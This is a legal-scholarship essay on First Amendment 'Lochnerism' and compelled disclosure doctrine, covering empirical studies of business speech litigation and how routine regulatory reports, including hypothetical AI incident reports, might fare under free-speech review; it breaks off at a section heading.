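Lawyers who think Lochner was wrong disagree about why. Many repeat the old complaint that the Court invented a right. Bernstein (2018) quotes a scholar who calls it a "made-up, atextual invention", and Justice Thomas has made the same objection. The most natural reply to the charge of First Amendment Lochnerism is that, if inventing a right was the error, today's Court has not repeated it, because the First Amendment names the freedom of speech. French (2019) answers the critics directly in *This Isn't Lochner, It's the First Amendment*, and Enrique Armijo (2020) also disagrees with them in *Faint-Hearted First Amendment Lochnerism*.

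Shanor responds that the First Amendment's text limits judges less than it seems to. Contracting is only one of the things people do through speech, so a right to speak can reach more laws than a right to contract did. She also thinks the text makes the new doctrine more durable, because a conservative justice can denounce Lochner and still vote for a business that brings a speech claim.

The textual reply answers the accusation that judges made up a right, but it doesn't settle whether a nutrition label violates that right. The amendment does not define "the freedom of speech", and for most of its history the Court did not think the phrase included advertising.

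*Freedom of Contract and the "Political Economy" of Lochner v. New York* distinguishes the complaint about economic theory in Justice Holmes's dissent from his accusation that the majority struck down a law the legislature had authority to pass. The second is closest to what Shanor and Kagan fear. But every constitutional right takes some decisions away from legislatures, and if that alone were the error, *Barnette* would be Lochnerism too. The critics must also argue that judges are overriding legislatures in cases where the reason for protecting speech doesn't apply.

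A few writers reject the premise that Lochner was wrongly decided. The columnist George Will has argued that the country needs more decisions as wise as Lochner, so he would take the comparison as praise.

The Lochner era's record was milder than its reputation, which further complicates the comparison. Kessler and Pozen concede that it is "probably a stretch" to blame First Amendment law for inequality as directly as critics blame the constitutional law of that era. Shanor, by contrast, argues that courts could strike down more laws under modern doctrine, because judges then did not treat rights as trumps in the way that strict scrutiny does now. Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar, grants the historical parallels but doubts that the Court revived Lochner by overprotecting commercial and corporate speech.

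### Who benefits from commercial speech

White's point in Zauderer, that the law protects commercial speech for the customer's benefit, goes back to the 1976 case on drug prices. Virginia's ban on advertising those prices had made it harder for customers to shop around, and a consumer group's lawyers helped overturn it. That history is a good answer to the Lochner charge in cases about advertising bans, because Joseph Lochner's liberty of contract did nothing comparable to inform his customers. An analysis from the libertarian Cato Institute argues that protecting commercial speech serves listeners as well as speakers.

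The same reasoning leads to the opposite result for required disclosures. Chen relies on the constitutional scholar Robert Post, who argues that bans and disclosure duties are not equivalent in commercial speech, because a ban takes information from customers while a duty to disclose gives them more. A court that strikes down a true and useful disclosure is therefore protecting the seller's wish to stay silent rather than its customers, and that looks a lot like protecting the economic liberty at issue in Lochner. The company may still have a good case if the statement would mislead customers or overwhelm them with detail, but that case also relies on the listeners' interest.

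The charge is stronger against compelled speech doctrine than against the protection of advertising. Chen says he has been more reluctant than others to join the outcry over Lochnerism, because some of the disputed cases might also support broader protection for traditional speech, but he finds the worry much more serious in the Court's recent compelled speech cases.

### Chen's regress argument

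Chen starts from NIFLA's condition that a required fact be "uncontroversial" for Zauderer review to apply. Shiffrin (2020), in *Compelled Speech and the Irrelevance of Controversy*, similarly complains that the Court gave this word independent force without supplying criteria for it. Chen considers two possible meanings. If "uncontroversial" means true, it adds nothing to "purely factual". If it means undisputed, a company can defeat a disclosure rule by disputing the fact or by pointing to members of the public who do.

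He imagines a rule requiring car manuals to say that most scientific evidence links climate change partly to human activity, including driving. The statement is accurate, but many Americans reject it. He also mentions false beliefs about masks and the 2020 election. If widespread disbelief makes a fact controversial, the legal status of a disclosure depends on how many people wrongly reject the fact it states.

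Limiting "controversial" to disputes about accuracy would not fit NIFLA, where the controversy was about abortion and not about the facts in the notice. Chen argues that a company in any regulated field can shift the dispute in the same way. A candy maker may accept the calorie count on its wrapper but deny that customers need it. It may then deny that government should regulate food labels, and some people deny that government is legitimate at all. Chen calls this an infinite regress, in which every required fact is controversial because regulation itself is.

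The regress argument shows that the Court's standard has no clear stopping point, but courts can still limit it. They can hold, as Post urges, that a speaker's objection alone doesn't make a disclosure "controversial," or they can reserve that word for the fiercest moral disputes, such as abortion. The argument is therefore better as a criticism of the wording in NIFLA than as a prediction that calorie counts will disappear. It does identify a real risk for new rules, since judges have little guidance on how much public disagreement makes a disclosure controversial.

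Chen proposes a different default. A required factual disclosure should be constitutional if the facts are objectively true, the disclosure is reasonable in content and scope, and publishing it advances a legitimate state interest. He would apply this beyond commercial speech, which would spare judges the difficult question of whether a document is commercial. He allows several exceptions:

- **Political and religious speech.** A state could not make a candidate's supporters recite the candidate's travel budget whenever they ask for donations.
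- **Characterizations.** A state could require a doctor to mention alternatives to abortion, but not to describe abortion as murder.
- **Undue burdens.** A disclosure could cost too much, or crowd out the speaker's own message.
- **Bad faith.** A state could not make animal rights groups post accurate information about the nutritional value of meat, because the groups do not sell food and the real purpose would be to undermine them.

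The exception for characterizations is the most important and the hardest to apply. A compelled characterization is a required statement that judges, predicts or labels rather than states a fact. Chen's examples include a graphic image of a smoker with a hole in his throat and the word "slaughtered" on a meat label, which regulators later let companies replace with "harvested". Another is a rule requiring companies to say whether their products were "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that financed armed groups in and around Congo. A federal appeals court objected that the phrase assigned moral blame for a war.

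Rebecca Tushnet, another First Amendment scholar, raised two objections. The first is that lawyers would argue about whether a fact's wording is value-laden instead of whether the fact is controversial. The second is that Chen seems to distrust emotion, which people need to reason well. Chen concedes that hard cases would remain but expects fewer of them, because a company would have to show that the wording had turned a fact into an ideological statement. He agrees that emotion has a place in deliberation and would let the government use alarming images in its own campaigns, but he objects to making private companies carry them.

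His rule is also hard to apply to uncertain facts. Chen cites the legal scholar Jane Bambauer's distinction between accepted knowledge, which experts can verify to a high standard, and contested knowledge, which they cannot yet verify. The phrase "objectively true" suits accepted knowledge well but is much less helpful for an estimate of a new product's risks, which may be honest and useful long before anyone can show it is right.

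### An ingredient list and a slogan

Suppose a state requires a bakery to print the ingredients on every bread wrapper, and then requires it to print "Live Free or Die" as well. Both rules require particular words, so both are content-based under NIFLA, and both cost the bakery very little. A critic who relied only on the claim that judges should leave economic policy to legislatures would have to defend both rules and call it Lochnerism when a court struck down the slogan, a conclusion few critics would accept.

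Some lawyers want all speech to get the same protection, a position that Floyd Abrams, a leading First Amendment advocate, has summed up as "Liberty is liberty". Shanor replies that this principle would subject nutrition labels, airplane safety information and exit signs to strict scrutiny.

Chen's approach separates the two rules. The ingredient list gives true information about the bread that a customer with an allergy needs, and no one takes it as a statement of the baker's beliefs. The slogan states no fact about the bread, and it turns the wrapper into a billboard for the state, as New Hampshire did with George Maynard's car. The Lochner charge is persuasive against a court that reviews the list as strictly as the slogan, but it has no force against one that only protects the baker from the slogan. NIFLA's reasoning is open to the charge because it makes strict scrutiny the starting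 point for both, and judges can avoid strict scrutiny of the list only by applying Zauderer.

Many real disclosures fall between these examples. San Francisco required advertisements for sugary drinks to warn that the drinks contribute to obesity, diabetes and tooth decay, and to identify the warning as the city's message. A panel of the Ninth Circuit doubted that the warning was accurate. A larger group of the court's judges reheard the case in 2019 and also ruled for the beverage industry, but on the ground that the warning was too burdensome, so they did not have to decide whether a disputed health claim is more like an ingredient or a slogan.

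## Studies of how often businesses bring and win free speech cases

The dispute over First Amendment Lochnerism is partly about how often businesses bring free speech claims and how often they win. Several researchers have counted these cases, but they disagree on some basic facts, mainly because they define a business case differently. None of them counts challenges to disclosure laws separately, and no study since 2020 appears to have done so for the lower courts.

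### The business share of the Supreme Court's speech cases

In *Corporate Speech & the First Amendment*, Coates (2015), who teaches business law at Harvard, studied whether corporations were displacing individuals as the direct beneficiaries of the First Amendment. For 423 Supreme Court decisions on speech, press and assembly from 1946 to 2014, he recorded whether the case involved a business, an individual or some other party, and who won. He then compared the cases before and after 1976, when the Court struck down Virginia's ban on advertising drug prices.

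Before 1976, 26% of the cases, about 1.5 a year, involved a business. Afterwards 34% did, or 2.2 a year, while cases involving individuals fell from 4.3 a year to 3.6. The rise is statistically significant but smaller than suggested by Coates's headline claim that "nearly half" of First Amendment challenges now benefit businesses. By his own figures, the business share of the Supreme Court's speech cases has stayed between about 35% and 40% since the late 1980s. His count also includes cases in which the business was defending a law, as employers did in the 1940s when unions argued that limits on picketing violated the First Amendment.

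Coates's more striking finding is that, until 1976, the only businesses that persuaded the Court to strike down a law on free speech grounds were those that sell speech, such as newspapers and film companies. He calls these "expressive businesses." After 1976, other companies began to win too. In 2002, for example, a group of pharmacies defeated federal limits on advertising the drugs they mixed to order.

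Coates helped organize the conference that produced his paper, and he sat on the legal advisory committee of the group behind it, Free Speech For People, which campaigns against constitutional rights for corporations. These ties are a reason to check his figures against someone else's.

Epstein, Martin and Quinn (2018), in *6+ Decades of Freedom of Expression in the U.S. Supreme Court*, looked for the same shift and did not find it. They used 338 cases from the 1953 to 2017 terms, included freedom of association, and counted a business case only if the business itself claimed a violation. By that count, businesses brought 32.7% of the cases before the Virginia decision and 30.2% after it. The only period that stood out was Chief Justice Warren Burger's tenure, from 1969 to 1986, when the share was 41.9%. His tenure overlaps with the years when Coates's figures rise most steeply. Under Chief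 Justice Roberts, the share was 12.5%, or five of 40 cases.

The Roberts Court's docket shows little sign that businesses have taken over the First Amendment. That Court has also heard fewer speech cases of every kind, about three a term compared with eight under Chief Justice Burger.

### Who counts as a business

Coates counted banks, broadcasters, restaurants and trade groups as businesses, and put churches, universities, unions and public interest groups in the "other" category. Bookstores, movie theaters, newspapers and publishers could fit more than one category, so he counted them as businesses if the case name included a word such as "Incorporated" and as individuals if it didn't. Two booksellers convicted of selling the same book could therefore be classified differently because only one had incorporated.

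The results depend heavily on whether media companies count as businesses. Including them makes free speech litigation by businesses look decades old, while excluding them leaves almost none before 1976 and makes the later growth look much steeper. Coates's data counts *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 decision that made it harder for officials to win libel suits, as a business case, although few people would call it a victory for deregulation. When the Times covered his study under a headline about corporations embracing the First Amendment, the magazine *Reason* pointed out that the Times is itself a corporation.

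Suits by nonprofits pose the opposite problem, because a count of who sued can miss much of what businesses gain from other people's cases. NIFLA would not count as a business case under Coates's rules, since the plaintiff was a network of pregnancy centers, yet no recent decision has done more to help businesses challenge disclosure laws. His list of appeals from 2014 includes a challenge to a city disclosure law by the Evergreen Association, which runs pregnancy centers in New York, and he classified the plaintiff as an individual.

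### How often businesses win

In Coates's data, businesses won 20% of their Supreme Court speech cases before the Virginia decision and 55% afterwards, while individuals' win rate rose from 41% to 55%. Epstein and colleagues found almost no change for businesses, which won 54.1% of the cases they brought before 1976 and 56.9% after. They found that the win rate for everyone else fell from 72.4% to 51.3%.

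The two studies nearly agree about the period since 1976 but differ greatly about the period before it. Coates's inclusion of businesses that were defending laws does not explain the gap, because he reports that leaving them out would lower the early win rate by about a third. The most likely explanation is that coders could disagree about whether to count the booksellers and theater owners of the 1950s and 1960s, who often had sympathetic cases, as businesses. The claim that businesses in general started winning only after 1976 is therefore doubtful, but the narrower claim that companies outside the media started winning then is better supported.

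In the Roberts Court, businesses won four of the five speech cases they brought (80%), while other claimants won 48.6% of theirs. The difference is not statistically significant, and with only five business cases, a few more could change the businesses' rate a lot. Since 2018, a billboard company, TikTok and the adult industry's trade group have lost, while a Colorado web designer has won.

Epstein and colleagues classified the speech in each case by whether it tended to promote liberal or conservative causes. Under Chief Justice Roberts, conservative speech won 69% of the time and liberal speech 21%. Justices appointed by Republican presidents supported conservative speech in 68% of their votes and liberal speech in 24%. Democratic appointees were more even, supporting conservative speech in 42% of their votes and liberal speech in 47%. These figures suggest that justices' sympathies affect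 their votes in speech cases, but they are weak evidence that those sympathies favor businesses.

The evidence that the Roberts Court is pro-business is stronger outside free speech. In *A Century of Business in the Supreme Court, 1920–2020*, Epstein and Gulati (2022) counted 4,070 cases, across all subjects, between a business and a non-business party. Businesses won 41% of these cases over the century and 63% of those decided under Roberts. He was the only chief justice in that period whose Court ruled for business more often than not.

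Some of that success may have little to do with the justices' views. The federal government usually does well in the Supreme Court, and it opposed the business in only 20.5% of such cases under Roberts, compared with 38% over the whole century. Businesses also hired more experienced lawyers. In the cases against the federal government for which Epstein and Gulati had data, 77% of the businesses' lawyers under Roberts had argued in the Supreme Court before, up from 36% under Rehnquist. Justices were about 11 percentage points more likely to vote for a business with such a lawyer.

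Epstein and Gulati chose not to compare the Lochner period with modern free speech cases, but they found that businesses won only 47% of their cases before the Supreme Court under Chief Justice William Howard Taft in the 1920s. That Court struck down minimum wage and child labor laws, and critics accused it of reviving Lochner. Businesses still lost most of their cases, so the win rate is a poor measure of Lochnerism. It gives a routine contract dispute the same weight as a ruling that stops every state from setting a minimum wage.

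### The appeals courts

Most disputes over disclosure rules end below the Supreme Court. Coates found 414 federal appeals decisions between 1980 and 2014 that cited *Central Hudson*, which set the usual test for commercial speech. The number rose from 50 in the first five years to 79 in the last five. Citations can rise just because a case is famous, so he made the same count for two other landmarks, *Mapp v. Ohio* on illegally obtained evidence and *Roe v. Wade* on abortion. Appeals courts cited both less often over time.

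Coates read the 2014 decisions one by one and found that a few mentioned Central Hudson only as an analogy, so a citation does not always mean that someone challenged a law. Businesses won five of the ten cases they took part in. Funeral companies wanted to use trade names that did not include a funeral director's name, a referral service for injured people wanted to use actors in its advertisements, and trade groups objected to meat labels and to reports on conflict minerals. Only one of the companies that sued, an outdoor advertising firm, was in the business of selling speech.

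The best recent figures come from *Intermediate Scrutiny as Proportionality Review in First Amendment Doctrine* (Valeska 2026), a study of whether intermediate scrutiny has become harder for governments to pass. It covers 434 federal appeals decisions from 2006 to 2025 and counts any relief for the challenger, even a preliminary injunction, as a win. Challengers won 40% of the time, compared with about 27% in an earlier study of the years 1983 to 2005. In commercial speech cases they won 47 of 85, or 55%, up from 38.5% and the highest rate of any category.

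Connecticut lost one of the 85 cases, over a requirement that insurance claims administrators name a competitor whenever they recommended a glass repair shop they owned. The appeals court noted that the state had received no consumer complaints under its earlier rule and could instead have required administrators to disclose their link to the shop. Valeska gives this as a typical example of judges asking for evidence that they once did not require.

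The 55% figure is probably too high for disclosure laws, however. The sample covers intermediate scrutiny, and the tests that Valeska lists do not include Zauderer, so a case in which a court applied Zauderer to a label and upheld it would normally be missing. Business lawyers believe that this happens often. The Washington Legal Foundation complains of a trial judge who chose Zauderer and then upheld a state's disclosure law without asking for any evidence that it would work, though the foundation does not count such rulings. If they are common, governments won most of the missing cases.

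These figures give some support to the first half of Shanor's argument about Lochner. Coates's list shows companies in ordinary trades using free speech claims against ordinary economic rules, and Valeska's results show that heightened review often causes the government to lose. Neither set of figures can show that the judges were wrong or what was wrong with Lochner.

### Laws that never reach a judge

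A win rate covers only the disputes that people took to court and did not settle. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that this selection pushes win rates toward 50%. When both sides can predict the outcome, they have little reason to pay for a trial, so the close cases remain. If the Supreme Court made free speech law much more favorable to business, states would stop defending their weakest laws and companies would try bolder claims. The win rate could then return to about 50% even though many more laws were vulnerable to challenge.

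Coates accepts that his figures since 1976 fit this theory, but he points out that it assumes both sides have similar stakes. A large company may gain from a favorable precedent for decades and can withstand losing several cases first. Disputes over statutes are also harder to settle, because the lawyers defending a statute cannot rewrite it. Even so, the success rate in Valeska's data may have risen from 38.5% to 55% because judges became stricter, legislatures passed more vulnerable laws, or businesses got better at choosing which laws to challenge.

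Businesses never challenge most disclosure mandates, so their win rate can be high even when courts strike down few mandates. For example, if a country had 1,000 mandates and businesses challenged 20 of them and won 12 of those cases, their win rate would be 60%, but courts would have struck down only 1.2% of all mandates.

That second figure can mislead as well, because businesses don't choose at random which mandates to challenge. A company that has printed ingredients on its packages for forty years has little to gain from suing over that requirement. It has more reason to challenge a new law on a politically prominent subject, because it has not yet paid to comply and courts have no settled view of the law. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 imaginary mandates are new and prominent, and that 18 of the 20 challenges are to those 50.

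| Invented figures | Mandates | Challenged | Struck down | Businesses' win rate | Share of mandates struck down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New and prominent | 50 | 18 | 11 | 61% | 22% |
| All others | 950 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 12 | 60% | 1.2% |

The totals are the same as before, but now more than a fifth of the new and prominent laws fail, while almost none of the old ones do. The table is reassuring about ingredient lists, but not about AI laws, which are both new and prominent. xAI has already sued over California's training data law.

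The threat of a lawsuit can also stop or weaken a law before it passes. *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention* reports that threatened litigation sometimes delayed stronger tobacco warnings by several years, including New Zealand's plain packaging law. The First Amendment had no role in New Zealand, but an American legislature has the same reasons to hesitate when threatened with a lawsuit. If legislatures in the invented country had shelved another 15 prominent bills after warnings from industry lawyers, 26 of 65 proposals would have failed, or 40%, and the official win rate would still be 60%. Some of those bills might have died anyway, which is one reason nobody can measure this effect well.

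Win rates also leave out delay. Congress ordered graphic warnings on cigarette packs in 2009. One appeals court upheld the statute, and another struck down the Food and Drug Administration's first attempt to carry it out. A tally would count those rulings as one win for each side. But about ten years passed after the agency's loss before the Fifth Circuit reviewed its second attempt in 2024, and cigarette makers kept selling packs without the pictures in the meantime.

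The studies would also count a ruling as one business win even if it affected many other laws. For example, if the Supreme Court confined Zauderer to misleading advertising, it might strike down one mandate and expose hundreds more to a stricter test.

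## Why routine reports to regulators have rarely been treated as compelled speech

Companies send government agencies a lot of information they might prefer to keep private. Employers log workplace injuries, factories report the toxic chemicals they release, and medical device makers tell the Food and Drug Administration when a device may have hurt someone. Most people with an income file a tax return. Lawyers call such filings routine regulatory reporting. Chen observes that factual disclosure mandates are so common that most people probably rarely think about them.

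Routine reports to regulators are statements that the law forces people to make. NIFLA treated a law as content-based if it makes someone deliver a particular message, and a tax form requires particular statements on every line. If judges applied this literally, tax returns would presumptively face strict scrutiny. In practice, few routine reports have faced any First Amendment review.

Why routine reports have rarely been treated as compelled speech matters for AI regulation. If the reason is that they go to an agency, a rule requiring developers to file confidential incident reports is safe from challenge, but a rule requiring them to publish safety frameworks may not be. If it is that the reports contain only facts, who reads them matters much less. Lawyers have offered several explanations, and the cases support some much better than others.

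### Speech outside the First Amendment

Frederick Schauer, a First Amendment scholar, argued that a lot of everyday speech lies outside the amendment's coverage, so courts never ask whether to protect it. One of his main examples was securities law, which controls in detail what companies tell investors, yet for decades hardly anyone thought of it as a free speech matter. Schauer doubted that legal doctrine explained these boundaries and pointed instead to politics, economics and culture.

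In Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association (1978), which concerned a lawyer who recruited a car accident victim in her hospital room, the Supreme Court observed that government regulates many communications "without offending the First Amendment". Its examples included information about securities, corporate proxy statements and price information that competitors exchange. The Court did not say whether the amendment doesn't apply to rules on these communications or whether the rules pass the relevant test. Several of the examples also involve limits on speech rather than duties to speak.

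The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, has since refused to exempt securities filings as a category. A rule on minerals that finance armed groups in and around Congo required listed companies to report both to the SEC and on their own websites. Business groups won part of their challenge to the rule in the D.C. Circuit's *Natl Assoc. of Manufacturers, et al v. SEC, et al* (2015). In an earlier opinion in the case, Judge Raymond Randolph asked why, if the "securities" label were enough to relax review, Congress could not make companies list their board members' political ideologies in annual reports. A law blog post, *name and shame no more* (2014), quotes that opinion's holding that the government could not make a company state on its website or in its report to the SEC that its products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The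 rest of the reporting duty remained in force.

The Ninth Circuit also applies First Amendment scrutiny to laws requiring disclosure, whether the information goes to an agency or to a customer, as Judge Lucy Koh (2025) wrote in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. Her opinion upheld Oregon's drug price reporting law, which the industry has now asked the Supreme Court to review in *PhRMA v. O'Day*. Schauer's account therefore describes how lawyers behaved for most of the twentieth century better than it describes current law.

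### Speech that is easy to justify

Courts could instead apply the First Amendment to routine reports and uphold nearly all of them. The First Circuit did roughly this in 2005, when companies that manage drug benefits objected to a Maine law that required them to disclose conflicts of interest to their clients. The controlling opinion, which Koh quotes, compared that duty to tax returns, accident reports and "literally thousands of similar regulations on the books". It required only that the disclosure be reasonably related to the state's purpose, and it treated that relationship as too obvious to need explaining.

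This approach depends on judges having a lenient test to apply. In American Meat Institute v. USDA (2014), the full D.C. Circuit broadened one such test, Zauderer, by holding that it reaches beyond disclosures that correct deception. The court upheld labels telling shoppers where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. A few months earlier, a panel of the same court had ruled against the SEC over its conflict minerals rule, partly because the rule had nothing to do with deception. The panel reheard the case after the meat decision and reached the same result, this time reasoning that Zauderer applies to advertising and product labels but not to reports to the SEC. It also dismissed as speculation the government's belief that the disclosures would weaken the armed groups.

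Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented. He found it strange that a disclosure about a product should face stricter review in a single yearly report than in an advertisement or on a label. His argument is stronger than the majority's, because a line in a government database interferes much less with a company's own message than a label on every package does.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, was more lenient in 2023. Business groups argued that the SEC was compelling speech by requiring listed companies to explain why they bought back their own shares. The court applied Zauderer, as Sokhansanj and Arnold note, and rejected the claim because a company only had to give its own reasons. The business groups still won under ordinary administrative law. The court held that the SEC had not properly answered comments about the rule's costs and benefits, and it later threw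 the rule out.

Oregon's case shows how uncertain the justification can be, since the trial judge and the appeals court both applied intermediate scrutiny to the same law and reached opposite results. The trial judge faulted Oregon for having no data to show that the reports would lower drug costs. Koh answered that a state may rely on evidence from elsewhere or even on history, consensus and common sense. She also identified a separate harm, that buyers negotiate from a weaker position because they know much less than manufacturers about why drugs cost what they do. Oregon is a large buyer itself, and its health agency spent more than $1.3 billion on prescription drugs in 2022 for people in Medicaid and the state's children's program. Koh's reasoning is persuasive for a market that states have studied for decades, but a state would have more trouble appealing to history to defend a report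 about a new technology.

### Reports that only the government reads

Two appeals courts have rejected compelled speech claims partly because the required information went to an agency. Richard Sindel, a lawyer, left information identifying the people who had paid him off a tax form he had to file about large cash payments. In United States v. Sindel (1995), the Eighth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not excuse him, because he only had to pass on facts his clients had given him, not spread a message he disagreed with. The court compared the duty to giving evidence in court, which government also needs to function.

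Full Value Advisors, a hedge fund, went further and resisted telling the SEC what it owned. Funds with at least $100 million in securities must file a list of their holdings every quarter, which the SEC publishes unless it grants an exception. Full Value feared that publication would drive up the price of shares it was still buying. It requested an exception but withheld the information the SEC needed to judge the request, and the SEC refused. In *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), Judge Janice Rogers Brown upheld the duty to report holdings to the SEC. She stressed that the agency was the only audience for these reports and found the requirement a rational way to decide which information deserved secrecy. The Supreme Court declined to hear the fund's appeal (Stride, 2011, *Fund's Disclosure Fight Falls Short In Supreme Court*).

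In Full Value, Brown held that the challenge to publishing the list of holdings was premature, because the SEC might still grant an exception. The decision therefore supports requiring confidential filings but leaves open whether the agency may publish them, though lawyers sometimes cite it as if it had approved the public list.

Sending a report only to the government does not put it beyond the First Amendment. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Supreme Court ruled against California's requirement that charities report their donors to the state, even though California had promised to keep the forms confidential. The ruling is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that confidentiality makes a report easier to defend. It rested on freedom of association, and Koh points out that nothing in it suggests the Court regarded the donor form as compelled speech.

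The Ninth Circuit used the donor ruling more aggressively in NetChoice v. Bonta (2024). California had required online businesses to report to the state on the risks their services posed to children, and argued that the First Amendment didn't apply because the reports were confidential. The court cited the donor case in rejecting that argument, and it applied strict scrutiny because the businesses had to give opinions about what might harm a child.

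Confidentiality can't explain why most routine reports aren't treated as compelled speech, because many of them are public. The Internal Revenue Service publishes charities' returns, and the law lets the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration release much of what companies send them. Anyone can request other filings under freedom of information laws.

### Publication by the agency

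The Supreme Court came closest to addressing publication in Riley, its 1988 decision on professional fundraisers. North Carolina had required fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of earlier donations had reached the charities. The Court struck down the requirement and suggested that fundraisers could instead file financial reports for the state to publish, which would give the public the same facts without making fundraisers state them while asking for donations. In 2000, the Tenth Circuit relied on Riley when it upheld Utah's reporting rules for fundraising consultants, even though Utah made the reports public and fundraising is fully protected speech.

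Koh uses Riley to support separate treatment for reports to government. PhRMA argues that such a report should start at strict scrutiny, like any other required statement, and escape it only if the report counts as commercial speech. Oregon would reserve strict scrutiny for reports that force someone to make a political or ideological statement. Koh prefers Oregon's approach and gives two examples of what is wrong with PhRMA's:

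- A state could more easily require price information in every television advertisement than in one annual report, because the advertisement is more clearly commercial speech.
- The tax form on which charities describe their work and finances would probably face strict scrutiny, because it isn't commercial speech at all.

She did not adopt Oregon's approach, however. She concluded that the drug price reports were commercial speech and would pass intermediate scrutiny even if the analysis started where PhRMA said it should. If the Supreme Court takes the case, it could settle which test applies to government reporting requirements, since PhRMA's first question includes that issue, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026).

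Judge Carlos Bea dissented on the free speech claim. He objected that Koh's preferred approach would create a loophole, because a legislature could have companies report information to an agency, which would then publish it, instead of making the companies disclose it themselves. The Supreme Court told North Carolina to do more or less that in Riley. Bea replied that the fundraisers' figures were in effect the price of their services, and so were commercial speech anyway. Koh saw no real difference between telling donors where their money goes and telling patients the reasons for a price increase.

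Bea argues more convincingly that facts are hard to separate from opinions. Oregon said at oral argument that a manufacturer could answer with a short list such as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return". Bea noted that this would be enough only if it really explained the increase. If a company raised a price because it expected tariffs to hurt its foreign competitors, he thought the law would force it to reveal that judgment. He also denied that drug prices are less political than hate speech, citing a 2024 poll in which 47% of respondents ranked lower drug costs among the most important issues for their vote.

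Although Bea wanted strict scrutiny for the demand that companies give their reasons, he accepted that Oregon could probably require them to report a drug's current and past prices, its time on the market, its sales revenue and the highest prices that buyers in other countries had paid.

### Reports that help listeners

Another explanation draws on Robert Post's point that required disclosures give customers more information. Koh uses similar reasoning. She argues that figures such as a drug's distribution costs have little meaning apart from the drug's sale, so they do not express a view the way a definition of hate speech does.

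This explanation suits meat labels, securities filings and drug prices. It works poorly for a tax return, which no customer sees. If the tax agency counted as the listener, the government could justify any demand for information by saying that it wants to hear the answer. Bea feared that result. He added that the Supreme Court had protected listeners in cases where somebody wanted to speak, such as the one about pharmacists who wished to advertise their prices. That is fair as history, but the same objection would apply to every labeling law, since each involves a company that might have preferred silence.

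### Laws that nobody challenged

Some reporting requirements may have avoided First Amendment review only because nobody sued. When Congress created the modern income tax in 1913 and the SEC in 1934, the Supreme Court had not yet decided Barnette. Commercial advertising had no First Amendment protection until the 1970s, and the Court did not apply compelled-speech doctrine to statements of fact until Riley in 1988. By then, companies had been filing many of these reports for decades and had staff who knew how to prepare them.

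Oregon's case suggests that companies also care more about some parts of a report than others. The state requires about a dozen kinds of information for each drug that costs at least $100 a month and whose price has risen 10% or more in a year. When PhRMA asked the trial judge to rule in its favor, its free speech arguments addressed only one item, the factors behind the increase. According to PhRMA, manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their reports by December 2023. Oregon had published none of them. Much of the industry's worry is evidently about what competitors might learn, more than about having to speak.

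An absence of lawsuits sets no precedent, so a court might be able to apply strict scrutiny to an old reporting duty without overruling anything. But judges give weight to history, so a duty becomes harder to attack after decades without a challenge. Business groups sued over California's climate laws before any reports were due, and Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports a split result.

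Across these cases, what a report has to contain predicts the outcome better than who receives it. Governments have successfully required people to report who paid them in cash, what a fund owns and what raised a drug's price. They have lost when companies had to admit that a product was not "conflict free" or judge what might harm children, even though both duties included a report to the government. The main exception is the donor case, where the government lost even though a list of names is purely factual, because the court was protecting the donors' privacy. The pattern rests on only a few cases, and judges still disagree about whether a company's reasons for a decision count as facts.

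### One incident report in three settings

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of an AI model. The law requires the developer to report the date, the model and how the intruder got in to a government agency. At first the agency keeps the report confidential. Then the legislature requires the agency to post it online. Finally, the legislature requires the developer to post the same words on its own website.

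| Explanation | Where compelled speech begins |
|---|---|
| Reports lie outside the First Amendment | Nowhere, as long as courts see the report as ordinary regulation |
| Reports are easy to justify | At the confidential report, although the government should win |
| Only the government reads reports | When the agency posts the report, or when the developer does |
| Reports help listeners | At the confidential report, but the developer's objection weakens as more people can use it |
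| Nobody sued | No answer, although a lawsuit becomes likelier once competitors can read the report |

Public posting by the agency is the hardest case for the explanation based on who reads the report. Brown emphasized the audience in Full Value, and posting adds the public to the report's audience. The court in Sindel asked whether the filer had to spread a message publicly, which a developer does not have to do when the agency posts the report. Riley supports the Sindel approach. Unlike both approaches, the listener explanation counts publication in the state's favor, because it gives outsiders useful information.

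PhRMA's approach would be the riskiest for the government. Even the developer's first, confidential report would face strict scrutiny unless a judge classified it as commercial speech, which a judge might not do because an account of a break-in doesn't propose a sale. Under the approach Koh prefers, the report would avoid strict scrutiny whether the agency keeps it confidential or posts it, because it takes no political or ideological position. But that approach covers only reports to government. If the developer, rather than the agency, has to post the report, strict scrutiny would again be the starting point unless a judge treats the report as commercial speech.

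If the form also asked the developer to state how much danger the theft poses to the public, that question could trigger strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit, even if only the agency read the answer, because the court in NetChoice treated a confidential report on risks to children as a demand for opinions.

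## The case for strict scrutiny when companies must characterize risk

A law that requires a developer to say how dangerous the theft of its model would be compels a characterization, because the answer is a judgment rather than a fact. The argument for applying strict scrutiny to such requirements is stronger than the argument for applying it to every disclosure, and some critics of compelled-speech doctrine accept part of the narrower argument.

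Compelled characterizations come in four kinds. A law may require a company to:

- label its own product harmful, as a cancer warning does,
- predict an uncertain harm, such as the chance that criminals will misuse the product,
- judge other people's speech, for example by rating books for sexual content, or
- answer in categories that the state chose, such as "extremism" or "disinformation".

The case for strict scrutiny rests on four claims about requiring companies to characterize risk. First, a characterization is an opinion, which courts protect more strongly than a factual statement about a product. Second, requiring a company to state that opinion makes it take the state's side in a dispute. Third, the requirement can work as indirect censorship, because a company that has to call something harmful will feel pressure to remove it. Fourth, the state can publish its own warning, so it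 doesn't need the company to speak for it. If all four claims hold, the state is forcing a company to take a position when a less restrictive method would work, which strict scrutiny is meant to prevent.

### Required opinions

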